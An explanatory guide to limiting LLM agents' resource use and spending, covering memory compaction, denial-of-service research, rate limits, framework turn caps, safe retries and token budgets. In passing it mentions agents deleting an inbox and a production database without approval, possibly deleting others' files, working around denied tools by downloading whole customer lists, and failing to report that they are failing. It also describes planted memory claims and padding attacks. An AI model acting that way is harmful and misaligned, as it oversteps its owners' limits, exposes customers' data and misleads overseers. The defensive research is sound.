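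That result supports deleting notes that are wrong rather than notes that are old. A 90-day expiry date would remove the March note just in time, but also a rule that was still valid. Deleting the least-used notes would risk losing instructions for rare emergencies. Withdrawing contradicted notes avoids both problems, but the host has to detect contradictions even when the notes are worded differently.

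Merging notes to save space can also erase the source of a claim. Suppose a note records that a customer claimed refunds need no receipt, and the host shortens it to "refunds need no receipt". The claim now looks like shop policy, whether the customer was mistaken or planted it deliberately. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls this "authority collapse" and reports that it occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each note with how much authority it carried eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

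After the inbox deletion, the agent told Yue that it had saved the approval requirement to memory as a hard rule. Chen's tests suggest that this offers limited protection. Compaction raised the violation rate by 45 percentage points when a rule reached the agent as a memory entry. The rate did not rise when the rule was in the system message, a set of fixed instructions that the host does not compact.

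### Full disks and exhausted machines

An agent's machine can run out of memory while the context window is nearly empty. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues describe an application that kept every exchange and tool result in the machine's memory but, by default, sent none of the earlier ones to the model. The context limit therefore never ended a long session, and the stored history could grow until the application failed.

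Luo and colleagues built a program called AgentDoS to find such weaknesses and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. It works in two stages:

1. It searches an agent's source code for places that store data in memory or on disk, and works out whether the agent releases the data after one answer, at the end of the session or never. It sets aside places that a user's request cannot influence or that already have a size limit.
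2. A language model writes ordinary-looking requests aimed at each remaining place. AgentDoS measures how much memory or disk space they use and revises the most promising ones. It reports a vulnerability if the agent stops responding.

The researchers tested 20 popular open-source agents and found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of them, including seven in AutoGPT and six in AgentScope. Fifteen of the vulnerabilities are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws.

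The paper reports that AgentDoS found 94.7% of the known vulnerabilities, but this probably overstates its coverage. The researchers manually checked 103 of the roughly 2,000 places that AgentDoS had examined but not flagged, and two of them were vulnerable. At that rate, about 39 vulnerabilities would remain among the unflagged places, and AgentDoS would have found only about half of the total. The sample is small, so the true number of misses could plausibly range from about 5 to 135.

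Many agents never delete what they download. One agent in the study, which collected papers for literature reviews, stopped each download after 30 seconds, or about 300 MB. It also limited the length of a session, but files from earlier sessions stayed on the disk. If the disk had 10 GB free, 34 downloads of that size would fill it. An attacker could do this in an afternoon. A department of researchers might also fill the disk in a month through normal use, and the person whose request then fails may have used little of the space.

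According to Luo and colleagues, developers keep so much data because they cannot predict which files an agent will need later. In five well-known applications, about 38% of the places that permanently stored data belonged to tools, such as those that download files. The rest served the developers' own purposes, such as logging.

### Limits on the machine

An operating system can limit how much of the machine each run may use. The host should set these limits from outside the sandbox, so that the agent cannot raise them.

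| Limit | What happens when a run reaches it | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | The system slows the program down or ends it | An idle program that still occupies memory |
| Working memory | The system refuses more memory or ends the program | Files piling up on the disk |
| Disk space | The program can't save any more data | A program that keeps everything in working memory |
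| Number of processes | The run can't start another program | One program that uses too much by itself |

A limit on processes matters most when programs start other programs. If a program and all its copies each started one new copy every second, there would be more than a million of them after 20 seconds. Each copy might be tiny, but together they would stop the machine from doing anything else.

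After Luo and colleagues reported that downloads could fill AutoGPT's disk, its developers limited each file to 100 MB and each run's folder to 1 GB. AutoGPT now also deletes the folder when the task ends. The folder limit prevents a run from filling the disk with a thousand small files, and deleting the folder keeps old ones from building up.

Limits on individual runs also have to account for the machine's total capacity. Ten simultaneous runs could fill a 10 GB disk without any of them exceeding its own 1 GB limit, so the host can make an eleventh run wait until another finishes. A tight limit can also block legitimate work. For example, a literature review that needs 1.2 GB of papers would fail in a 1 GB folder.

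An agent that receives an error because the disk is full may try to solve the problem itself, and one with a command line could delete someone else's files to free space. If each run can write only to its own folder, the agent can delete only its own work.

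## What do rate limits and call caps stop, and what do they miss?

An operating system can limit how much of the local machine a run uses, but most of an agent's calls go to other services. A rate limit controls how fast an agent can make those calls, and a call cap controls how many it can make in one run. Either can limit the damage from a runaway agent, but by different amounts.

### The token bucket

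Many services enforce rate limits with the token bucket algorithm. Its "tokens" are permits to make a call, not the units of text that models process. The bucket holds at most *b* permits and gains *r* each minute. Each call uses one permit, and when the bucket is empty, the service refuses the next call or makes it wait.

Over *t* minutes, an agent can use the permits that were in the bucket at the start and those that arrive later. The number of calls is therefore at most

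*b* + *r*·*t*.

With *b* = 10 and *r* = 10, an agent can make ten calls at once and then one every six seconds. Over eight hours, it can make 10 + 10 × 480 = 4,810 calls.

A simpler method counts the calls in each clock minute, then resets to zero. With a limit of ten, an agent could make ten calls in the last second of one minute and ten more in the first second of the next. The token bucket would allow only ten of those 20 calls. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company limits access to its models with a token bucket and may enforce 60 requests a minute as one a second. A short burst can therefore fail even if the total for the minute is low.

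The accounting agent that spent about $50,000 made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour. The bucket in the example would have allowed 610 calls in an hour, costing about $2,000. But if nobody had noticed for a day, it would have allowed 14,410 calls, costing about $48,000. A rate limit gives the owner time to react, which helps only if somebody is watching. A 50-call cap would have ended the run after the 50th call, however long that took.

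Rate limits and call caps would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent needed only one call to delete it. They also don't stop a single call from returning an enormous result.

### Other limits

Owners can also limit particular tools, the size of results or the value an agent transfers. The table describes common arrangements, though owners can often check the limit at a different point or count a different unit.

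| Limit | What it bounds | Where the check usually runs | What it counts across | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per minute | Speed | The service that receives the calls | An organisation, project or key | A slow loop that runs all night |
| Calls per tool | Use of one tool | Host | One run or user | The same work through another tool |
| Turns per run | Rounds of the agent's loop | Host | One agent's run | Many calls in one round |
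| Parallel calls | Load at any moment | Host or service | One run or organisation | A long series of single calls |
| Time | Length of a call or run | Host | One call or run | Fast, expensive calls |
| Result size | Text that one call adds to the history | Host or tool | One call | Many small results |
| Value moved | Money or goods lost | The service that moves them | A user or organisation | Harm without a price, such as a leak |

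Limits on value are most useful for tools that make payments or bookings. A limit of ten seats per booking would still let an attacker reserve 500 seats through 50 bookings, but a daily limit of 40 seats per customer would make the fifth booking fail. The shop could also limit the agent's refunds to €600 a day across all customers. An attacker with many accounts could then take no more than that each day, but could use up the allowance and block refunds to honest customers.

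Limits on result size also involve a trade-off. In the earlier 40-call run, an extra result of 100,000 tokens added 3.9 million input tokens. Cutting that result to 10,000 tokens would have reduced the addition to 390,000. But the host has to mark the result as incomplete, or the model may report that an order doesn't exist when it was only cut from the list. The host could save the full result in a file for the agent to search.

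### What frameworks count

Agent frameworks usually limit rounds of the agent's loop instead of individual tool calls. LangGraph, which represents an agent as a network of steps, stops a run with an error after 25 "super-steps" by default, according to its documentation. One super-step can include many tool calls if they run in parallel.

In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a post on LangChain's forum, a developer called nirgi was confused that a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had finished under a recursionLimit of 50. A reply based on the source code explains that each model call takes one super-step, and so does each round of tool calls, however many calls it contains. The 60 tool calls probably took about 16 rounds, so the whole run took about 34 super-steps.

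By the reply's formula, a simple agent that makes *N* model calls uses 2*N* super-steps: one to start the run, *N* for the model calls, and *N* − 1 for the rounds of tool calls between them. The default limit of 25 therefore allows 12 model calls and 11 rounds of tool calls. If the model requests ten lookups in every round, the agent makes 110 tool calls. With an extra step before each model call, perhaps to check the history, a limit of 50 would allow 16 model calls instead of 25.

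Other frameworks use different units and defaults.

| Framework | Default limit | What one unit includes | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 25 super-steps | One round of model or tool activity | An error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 turns in version 0.6.0 | One model call and the tool calls it requests | An error, or an answer that the developer has prepared |
| Claude Agent SDK | None | One model call and the tool calls it requests | An error result without a final answer |

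OpenAI's *Runner* defines a turn in the company's framework, but the default limit of 10 turns comes from documentation by another company, Tessl. The Claude Agent SDK lets developers run Claude Code's loop in their own programs. Anthropic says running this loop without limits is fine for well-defined tasks but warns that open-ended requests can run for a long time.

Anthropic's example of a short run shows how easily a developer can set the cap one turn too low. In the first three turns, the agent runs failing tests, reads the code, and then fixes it and reruns the tests. The fourth turn contains only the final message. With a cap of three, the agent would fix the code, but the run would end in an error before the agent told the user what it had done.

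The turn count also restarts if another user message is waiting when the Claude agent reaches its turn limit, and the agent goes on to that message. A program that keeps sending messages could therefore keep the agent running far beyond the limit.

A setting may also fail to take effect where the agent runs. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf reports that raising LangGraph's recursion limit to 100 worked on a local computer but not on the hosted service, where runs still stopped at 25. A developer who had lowered the limit to ten could likewise find that the agent runs past it. One LangChain component rejects limits below 25 on purpose because they would break valid runs. According to LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, it then uses the next available setting or the default.

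The reply to nirgi recommends separate limits on model calls and tool calls, such as 15 and 60, with a limit of 200 super-steps as a backup. The separate limits can end a run normally and keep its partial results. LangGraph's error doesn't return those results, although a developer who has saved the agent's progress can recover them or resume the run. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a similar option, in which the host returns a prepared message instead of an error. For a refund agent, the host should base part of that message on its log, because the customer needs to know whether the shop paid before the run stopped.

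Time limits have gaps too. The same forum thread includes code for a 30-second deadline that checks the clock only before each model call. That check can't interrupt a tool that hangs for ten minutes, so the tool needs its own timeout.

### The limits of model providers

Model providers set rate limits mainly to share their capacity among customers, and these limits are usually too high to stop one faulty agent. Anthropic's lowest standard limits for Claude Fable 5.2 are 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute, each applied separately. Cached input doesn't count toward the input limit, so with caching, all 400 of the support agent's repeated lookups could fit into one minute's allowance.

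At Fable 5.2's list prices, an organisation that used all of those input and output tokens would spend $8 a minute, or $480 an hour, plus the cost of any cached input. Anthropic's separate monthly spending cap might stop this sooner.

Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict how quickly usage can grow. Anthropic allows usage to rise each minute by a set amount above its recent peak. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their use by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. These restrictions could slow an agent that suddenly started a thousand helpers, even if the organisation was below its ordinary limits.

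Anthropic counts usage across the whole organisation, so one runaway agent can block all the others. To prevent this, an organisation can divide its work into workspaces with lower limits. In Anthropic's example, an organisation with 40,000 input tokens a minute limits one workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the rest.

OpenAI counts usage by organisation and project, not by individual user, so it can't tell which of the shop's customers is causing the traffic. It recommends that developers set their own limits for each user and consider a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds them.

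Other services have quotas that the agent shares with people and other programs. If the order system allows the shop 1,000 requests an hour, the 400 lookups leave 600 for everyone else. The host could allow each chat 20 requests an hour and reserve some of the quota for employees. OWASP recommends limiting frequent requests from each agent session, but a customer who opens 20 chats would get 20 times the allowance, so the host should also count requests by customer account.

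### Helpers with their own allowances

Delegation can make any per-agent limit ineffective. The 40 agents in the earlier example made ten model calls each, or 400 in all, so a cap of ten per agent would not have stopped any of those calls. Per-agent rate limits have the same weakness, since forty buckets, one per agent, with *b* = 10 and *r* = 10 allow 400 calls at once and 400 more every minute.

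One remedy is to limit both the number of helpers and the work each can do. valtahomes received code for this on LangChain's forum, in the thread *How to cap tool and sub-agent calls in DeepAgents?*. In the examples, a parent agent may start two helpers, and each helper may take six steps. Together, the helpers can then take at most 12 steps, as long as they can't start helpers of their own.

A shared limit avoids that problem. Docker's *Budget* describes a single limit on the money, tokens or working time used by all agents in a run, though Docker's software sets none by default. A host could also keep a shared count of tool calls, so 40 agents sharing a cap of 50 could make only 50 calls in total.

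The host has to check the shared count and add to it in one operation. Otherwise, if the agents have made 49 of their 50 calls and three helpers check the count at the same moment, all three can find one call left and go ahead, bringing the total to 52.

### How to retry after a refusal

A service that refuses a request because of a rate limit usually returns error 429, often with the number of seconds to wait. OpenAI advises developers to treat this delay as a minimum and add a small random amount. Without the random part, 40 helpers that received the same refusal would all retry at the same moment.

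If the service doesn't say how long to wait, the host can use exponential backoff, which means waiting longer after each failure. With waits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, a host makes six attempts and spends 31 seconds waiting. Adding random variation to the waits also helps. OpenAI counts failed requests towards the rate limit, so constant retries can keep the host rate-limited for longer.

OpenAI recommends limiting both the number of attempts and the total time. If the only time limit is one minute per attempt, six attempts can take six minutes plus the waits between them. Developers also need to know whether the library they use already retries requests, as OpenAI's official libraries do, because the number of attempts multiplies when the library and the host both retry.

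When an organisation reaches Anthropic's monthly spending cap, it receives the same error number as for a rate limit, but without a suggested delay. Retrying won't work until the next month begins or Anthropic raises the cap, so the host has to read the error's details before deciding whether to try again.

It is usually better for the host to handle the waiting than to send each refusal to the model. The host uses no model tokens while it waits, whereas each retry the model requests needs another model call with the full history. The model may also try to work around the refusal. Anthropic notes that Claude typically tries another approach or reports that it couldn't continue when the host denies it a tool. An agent that can no longer look up single orders might download the whole order list instead, which could use more of the quota and expose other customers' data.

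### Retrying a payment safely

Retrying a lookup is usually harmless, but retrying a payment can send the money twice. Suppose the support agent requests a €60 refund and the payment provider pays it, but the connection fails before the reply arrives. The connection error doesn't show whether the refund was paid. A timeout causes the same problem, because the provider may still pay the refund after the host stops waiting.

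Payment systems can prevent duplicate payments with a request identifier, often called an idempotency key. The host creates the identifier before the first attempt and sends the same one with every retry. If the provider has already completed a request with that identifier, it returns the saved result instead of paying again.

Each intended refund needs its own identifier, which stays the same if the model repeats the tool call. If the host instead creates a new identifier for each call, it will pay twice when the model receives an error and requests the refund again. The host could build the identifier from the order number and the reason for the refund. The €60 for the broken lamp and the €9 for return postage would then have different identifiers, so the shop could pay both, but only once each.

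### Detecting repeated calls

A host can often stop a loop before it reaches the call cap by checking for repeated calls. It records each call's tool name and arguments in a standard form, so that differences in spacing or argument order don't matter, and compares each new call with recent ones. It also has to compare longer sequences of calls to detect an agent that alternates between two calls.

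A check for repeated calls is more accurate if it also compares the results. An agent that looks up the same order three times and gets the same reply each time has probably learned nothing from the last two calls, but if the reply has changed from "packing" to "shipped", the repeated call was useful.

Even identical calls with identical results can be legitimate. An agent may check a two-minute job every ten seconds and get the same "not ready" reply 11 times before the job finishes. The host can reset its count of repeated calls whenever a coding agent changes a file, so that the agent can rerun a test after each change. But an agent that alternates between useless changes and failed tests would then escape detection.

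A false alarm can stop a run that would have succeeded. In *Stop Going in Circles*, 24 runs succeeded despite repetition. False alarms can also outnumber real ones even when the detector is fairly accurate. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 runs are stuck, and the detector catches 19 of them but also flags 3% of the other 980. That gives about 29 false alarms, so about 60% of all alarms are wrong. A host could therefore start by telling the model that it has made the same call before. If the agent persists, the host could make it wait or block that call, and end the run only if neither works.

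Repeated-call detection also misses loops in which the arguments keep changing, as in the earlier hotel search. A malicious tool can require different text in each call. A call cap still works in these cases because it counts calls whether or not they look alike.

### How tight a cap should be

Default caps in popular frameworks range from ten turns to no limit, so they are a poor guide to the right cap. LangGraph's troubleshooting page notes that complex agents may reach the framework's default limit without being stuck, and gives an example that raises the limit to 1,000.

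With that change, a simple agent could make 500 model calls instead of 12, about 40 times as many, but its total input could be about 1,300 times as large. With the earlier example's 5,000 tokens of opening text and 2,000 tokens of tool results per round, the maximum total input would rise from 192,000 tokens to 252 million if the host never shortened the history.

An owner can choose a cap by recording how many calls successful runs need. Suppose the shop tries its agent with a high cap and 950 refunds succeed, 940 of them within ten calls and the rest within 18. A cap of ten would interrupt about 1% of the successful refunds. A cap of 18 would interrupt none of them and let a stuck agent make only eight more calls. The higher cap is probably better for cheap lookups. If each call cost $3, as in the accounting case, the shop might prefer the lower cap and have an employee finish the other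 ten refunds.

These figures would be less reliable if the host told the model about the cap. The model might then skip a useful check to finish within the cap, so some of those runs could end with the wrong refund.

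## Can a spending limit be enforced without breaking the task?

A budget in tokens or dollars controls an agent's bill directly, while a cap on calls controls it only loosely because one call can cost a hundred times as much as another. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system that had no such budget. Two of its agents got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed, running up a bill of $47,000.

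A budget is harder to enforce than a call cap. The host can count a call before making it, but the exact cost is available only afterwards. A budget can also end a run just before the agent finishes, so the owner pays for the work and gets nothing.

### Why a check after each call comes too late

The simplest budget adds up the cost of finished calls and stops the run when the total reaches the limit. Suppose the limit is $1.00, the run has spent $0.80, and the next input has 20,000 tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's uncached prices, that input costs $0.16 and each 1,000 tokens of output cost $0.04. The run is still below its limit, so the host makes the call. If the model writes 4,000 tokens, the call costs $0.32 and the run ends at $1.12.

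Some designs allow spending to exceed the limit. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026), a paper on dividing a budget among a stream of requests, lets the last call cross the limit, uses its answer and refuses everything after it. The overshoot is always less than the cost of that call. This may be tolerable when each call costs little compared with the budget, but an attacker who can make one input enormous can also make the overshoot enormous.

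In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) gave a looping agent a two-cent budget and ran it under five existing arrangements. All five exceeded the budget in every one of 30 runs. Three limited only the number of rounds, so they couldn't enforce a spending limit. The other two tracked spending but checked it after each call. A sixth program, which set money aside before each call, never exceeded the budget. The 30 runs were nearly identical, so they show how the mechanisms work but don't provide 30 independent pieces of evidence.

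### Reserving the largest possible cost

The program that never overshot used reserve-and-settle accounting, which has four steps:

1. The host works out the largest amount the next call could cost, from the length of the input and the most output it will allow. This is the quote.
2. It reserves that amount. If the budget doesn't have enough left, it refuses the call.
3. It makes the call.
4. It charges the actual cost and returns the rest of the reservation to the budget.

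In the example above, the host allows up to 4,000 tokens of output, so the quote is $0.16 + $0.16 = $0.32. Only $0.20 is left, so the host refuses the call. The run stays within its $1 limit, but the refusal may have been unnecessary, because the call would have cost $0.18 if the model had written only 500 tokens.

*Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, reduces this problem by lowering the output limit to what the remaining budget can cover. Here, the $0.04 left after paying for the input would buy 1,000 tokens of output. The model call can go ahead, but the output may be cut off in the middle of a tool call.

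Reservations matter most when calls run in parallel. Suppose $0.50 is left and two helpers each request a call quoted at $0.32. If the host only compares each quote with the balance, both calls pass, and together they could cost $0.64. With reservations, the host sets aside $0.32 for the first call, which leaves $0.18, so the second has to wait. If the first call costs only $0.18, the host returns $0.14 to the balance. That brings it to $0.32, just enough for the second call to start.

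*Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, distinguishes checking a budget from reserving part of it, which sets the money aside. Khan tested this with three parallel calls that cost 23 units each and a budget of 60. When the calls shared a counter without reservations, all three ran and spent 69. With reservations, each call had to reserve its quoted price of 31, so only one fitted and the run spent 23. Two calls would have cost only 46, but their quotes added up to 62. Dividing the budget equally among the three helpers was worse still, because an allowance of 20 could not cover a quote of 31.

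Dividing the budget makes delegation safer when the shares are large enough. In *Concordat*, an agent that hands work to a helper gives up part of its own budget, so the two can't both spend it. Ye and Tan generalize this into a rule that the helpers' combined budgets may not exceed the parent's. The rule needs careful code. An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 100 units could give a helper −50 and end up with 150.

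Khan's own program is written in Rust, whose compiler rejects code that copies a budget or spends it twice. This prevents errors when a programmer forgets to lock a shared counter. For a single agent, Khan found that a four-line Python counter worked just as well.

### When the quote is wrong

A quote that is too high leaves part of the budget unused. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. In a test with a cap of five cents and 40 small tasks, the host ran 22 tasks and refused 18, although it had spent only about four cents. Asking the provider to count the input tokens made the quotes almost exact, but added one or two seconds to every call.

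A quote that is too low breaks the guarantee. Khan warns that providers may bill for a model's hidden reasoning on top of the host's output limit. For such models, the host has to rely first on the provider's own limits on reasoning and use its budget as a backup. A price rise during a run would also make the quote too low.

The host may also never learn what a call cost, for example because the connection failed. *Agent libOS* then charges the full reservation unless it has a better measurement. That protects the budget, but it can't reverse anything the call did, such as a refund that has already gone out.

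### One allowance for each subtask

Reserve-and-settle accounting caps total spending, but one stuck step can still use up the whole budget. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (November 2026) propose a defence that also limits each part of a task.

The host fixes the list of subtasks before the run starts. For the shop's refund agent, these might be finding the order, issuing the refund and writing to the customer. Each subtask has its own tools, its own token allowance and a completion test that the agent can't see. The agent may change its plan within a subtask, but it can't add a subtask, because that would add another allowance.

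When the agent says the refund is done, the host checks the shop's payment records and opens the next subtask only if they confirm the refund. It also replaces the finished subtask's history with a short list of facts, so any padding in that history no longer adds to later inputs. The host builds this list by fixed rules, without a model call.

A subtask gets its allowance once, and retrying, restarting or renaming the agent doesn't renew it. The host sets the amount near the top of the range that ordinary runs needed, according to its records. Before each call, the allowance has to cover the tokens already used plus the call's quote, which is its input plus the most it may write. Suppose a subtask makes three calls that use 6,000, 7,000 and 8,000 tokens. If the third has 7,500 tokens of input and may write up to 16,000, its quote is 23,500. The allowance must then be at least 6,000 + 7,000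 + 23,500 = 36,500 tokens, although the subtask ends up using only 21,000.

If a subtask uses up its budget, or the host detects a loop, ordinary work stops and the host can attempt a recovery. It first checks what the earlier calls did. If it can't tell whether a refund went through, for example, it must not issue the refund again. It then builds a new input from facts it has verified, leaves out the suspicious material and lets the agent continue.

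Recovery has its own pool of tokens, which nobody can refill. In the experiments, the pool held 10% of the run's total budget, and a run could attempt at most three recoveries. A run with a total budget of 400,000 tokens, for example, would have 40,000 for recovery. If the first attempt used 25,000, the remaining 15,000 would not cover another call with a 16,000-token output limit.

### What the budget saved and what it cost

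Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents mostly handle customer service requests. The baseline agent had the same list of subtasks but no budgets or recovery. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash and no attack, both versions succeeded on 76% of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the baseline succeeded on 83% of tasks and the version with the defence succeeded on 86%.

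The next table gives the Qwen results for the heaviest version of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens, baseline → defended | Reduction | Success, baseline → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding added after up to four tool calls | 274,700 → 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% → 43% |
| One tool result enlarged by 512 KiB | 912,800 → about 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 → 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% → 48% |

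The defence saved little under the false errors, partly because four errors raised the baseline's resource use by only about 22% over a normal run. The errors did much more damage to the work, since success fell from 76% to below 50% with or without the defence. A spending limit can't help much against an attack that makes tasks fail while adding little to resource use.

Under the heaviest padding, the defence saved about 62,000 tokens per task but lost about 18 of the 127 tasks that the baseline would have completed. That many tokens would cost roughly $0.50 as uncached input to Fable 5.2 and much less with Qwen. Whether the saving justifies the lost tasks depends on what a finished task is worth, but a shop would probably rather pay that amount than leave a customer without a refund. The five-point gain under false errors is only about six tasks and could be chance. With DeepSeek, the defended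 agent did worse than the baseline under the heaviest version of both attacks.

The system depends heavily on recovery. When Chen and colleagues switched it off, the average success rate across all strengths of each attack fell from 58% to 21% under padding, from 64% to 23% under oversized results, and from 55% to 31% under false errors. A budget that only ends the run therefore gives an attacker another way to stop the task. Recovery used between 19% and 39% of its pool, or at most about 4% of the total budget. It probably worked well because the fresh input left out the attacker's text. More tokens alone would have let the agent keep rereading the padding.

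### Would a simpler limit do as well?

The baseline had a step limit and a deadline, but no limit on its tokens or the size of a tool result, so the 76.9% reduction is hard to interpret. A 512 KiB result contains very roughly 100,000 tokens, and the baseline resent it with every later call. A host that cut every result to 10,000 tokens would have avoided most of this token use without any subtasks, completion tests or recovery pool.

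Chen and colleagues' system limits result size and clears the history between subtasks. Either could account for much of the saving. They did not test the baseline with a size limit or with one reserved budget for the whole run, so their results show that the complete system works but not that an owner needs all of it.

*Persistent Billable State* tests simpler limits against attacks that inflate the results of an approved tool. Zhang, Xia and colleagues had the host apply four checks before sending any tool result back to the model. They tried strict, moderate and relaxed settings.

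| Check | Moderate setting | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Input size | 20,000 tokens in one input, 50,000 in a session | Very long histories |
| Growth | 10,000 tokens more than the last input, or a smaller jump that is large compared with the first input | Sudden padding |
| Repeated calls | Five rounds of tool calls in a row, three calls in a round, 15 in all | Loops with small results |
| Total spend | $0.10 | Long outputs and anything the other checks miss |

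The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks, and the checks stopped all of them at every setting. The growth check stopped most of them. Recorded attacks can't adapt to the checks, so the researchers also wrote sequences that stayed below the growth threshold, and the other checks caught those. The most expensive sequence cost $0.105, slightly over the limit, because the spending check runs after the call and so has the weakness described earlier.

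The live tests gave similar results. In one set of 25 attacks, the checks stopped 23, and a provider's limit on input size rejected the other two before the checks did. In a second set, which used an MCP connection, the checks blocked all ten attacks and let all 20 harmless four-step tasks finish.

The checks differed in how often they raised false alarms. The growth check interrupted only 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs, but the limit of five consecutive rounds stopped all 60 workflows that needed eight to twelve steps, which makes it useless for long work. Zhang, Xia and colleagues then revised the limit to account for how fast the history was growing. The revised limit interrupted none of the 60 workflows, although the spending check ended seven of them. The full set of checks still stopped all 41 attacks.

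A much simpler rule, a fixed ceiling of 20,000 input tokens, also blocked the researchers' six types of attack and caused no false alarms in the 1,050 ordinary runs. It acted after about 26% of the attack's effect had got through, compared with 5% for the growth check. With sums this small, many owners would accept the delay in exchange for a rule they can write in one line.

But those ordinary runs had at most eight turns. The 40-call run from the earlier cost example starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per call, so it would hit the ceiling at its ninth call. A single long research paper would trip both the ceiling and the growth check. Thresholds that suit a refund agent would stop a research agent almost immediately.

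### How common are such safeguards?

Zhang, Xia and colleagues also looked for safeguards in public code for MCP servers and the software that connects them. They examined the full code of 95 randomly chosen repositories and found at least one of the four kinds of limit in 17 (about 18%). With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 27%. Only one repository limited cost, and none had all four kinds.

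These figures are weak evidence of how well hosts protect themselves, because a tool server is the wrong place for most of these limits. The server has no information about how often the host will resend a result or how much money the user has left. The researchers reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python software, who closed the report and replied that the host application is responsible for limiting what goes back to the model. The audit also can't detect limits that an operator sets outside the code. It does show that a host shouldn't rely on the tool server to keep results small.

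In January 2026, Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks and found that all of them had limits on rounds and time, but none had a cost budget. Khan collected 63 confirmed overruns from public bug reports between 2023 and 2026. In one, a loop in Claude Code's compaction cost a user $235 in four days. Developers often fixed such faults within a day or two, but only after users had been charged. Khan searched specifically for overruns, so the collection can't show how often they happen.

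### When nobody can foresee the cost

All these limits need a number, which is hard to choose for open-ended work. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models each attempt 500 software repairs four times. For the same model and repair, the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many.

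Experts' time estimates were a weak predictor of token use. About 11% of the repairs they expected to take over an hour used fewer tokens than the average 15-minute repair. The models were no better at predicting their own use, with forecasts that were consistently too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents were also too optimistic during runs and kept using up their budget on tasks they were unlikely to finish instead of warning the user. An owner who relies on the agent's estimate will therefore tend to set the budget too low, and a failing agent may not report that it is failing.

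Costs are easier to predict for a whole class of tasks than for a single task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that costs varied by a factor of only 1.34 when agents repeated a coding task from identical instructions, and concludes that the distribution of costs takes little effort to predict. The factor of 30 describes the worst cases, so the two findings are compatible. A company that runs thousands of similar repairs can set a sensible limit from its own records, even if it can't predict the next one's cost. The host can also update its estimate during a run, as *TokenCast* is designed to do. *TokenCast*'s forecasts had on average 14.5% less error than the best alternative in each comparison.

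Chen and colleagues' method can't set an allowance if the agent fails more than about 5% of the training tasks, because it treats each failed task as having infinite demand. Yet in the banking tasks, agents succeeded only about half the time in the final test. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers obtained usable allowances there. They could have repeated each training task until it succeeded, but an allowance based only on successes would be a poor guide to how long to let a difficult task continue.

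A budget that is too small can do more damage than the overspending it prevents. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* by having an agent try four times to repair each of 136 small programs with bugs. They tested three budgets, and the table gives the results for the middle one, twice the estimated cost of a single attempt.

| Condition | Repairs that succeeded | Tokens per run |
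|---|---|---|
| No budget, only a ceiling of 40,000 tokens | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget enforced, agent not told | 53.5% | 630 |
| Budget enforced, agent told | 57.9% | 609 |
| Budget enforced, agent given an unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 |

The budget lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens used per successful repair to about a twelfth. Most of that reduction came from stopping long, failing runs early. Without the budget, 136 of the 544 runs reached the 40,000-token ceiling, and if they used close to that amount, they account for over 90% of all the tokens. A somewhat looser budget would probably have allowed many of the lost repairs and still stopped the hopeless runs.

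Telling the agent about its budget didn't help. The agent that was told did slightly worse than one given an irrelevant sentence of the same length, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The experiment used a fairly small open model on short tasks, so a stronger model with a longer job might plan better. For now, an owner has no good reason to expect a sentence in the prompt to replace a limit in the host or reduce the limit's effects on the task.

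### Extending the budget when the work is advancing

A host can start with a small budget and release more as the agent makes progress, but the host must be able to verify that progress. If the agent's own report were enough, an agent that mistakenly reported being nearly finished could keep receiving more budget. An attacker could cause the same problem by feeding the agent false signs of success.

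Zhang, Xia and colleagues compared a fixed budget with an extendable one on 24 workflows of ten milestones each. The fixed budget was $0.10. The extendable budget started at $0.10 and could rise to $0.13 after the seventh milestone and $0.16 after the tenth, so that the agent could write its answer. The agent completed 22 workflows with the extendable budget and 13 with the fixed one. The fixed budget cut off nine runs, all after they had passed nine of their ten milestones.

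The average run cost $0.113 with the extendable budget and $0.099 with the fixed one. But the extendable budget cost less per completed workflow, about $0.12 compared with $0.18, because so much of the spending under the fixed budget went to work that was then discarded.

The comparison doesn't show that checking progress caused the improvement, because the second version also had more money available. The fixed version might have completed just as many workflows with a budget of $0.16. Caching may also have contributed, since eight of the nine interruptions happened when the fixed version ran first. The researchers acknowledge that separating these effects would require giving both versions the same maximum budget.

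Checking progress should help most when runs get stuck early. With a fixed budget of $0.16, a run that never reached its seventh milestone could waste the full amount, while the extendable budget would stop it at about $0.10. Over thousands of runs, the savings could pay for many of the extensions. An attacker could still let the task advance slowly to unlock the later amounts, but could not push spending past the final limit.

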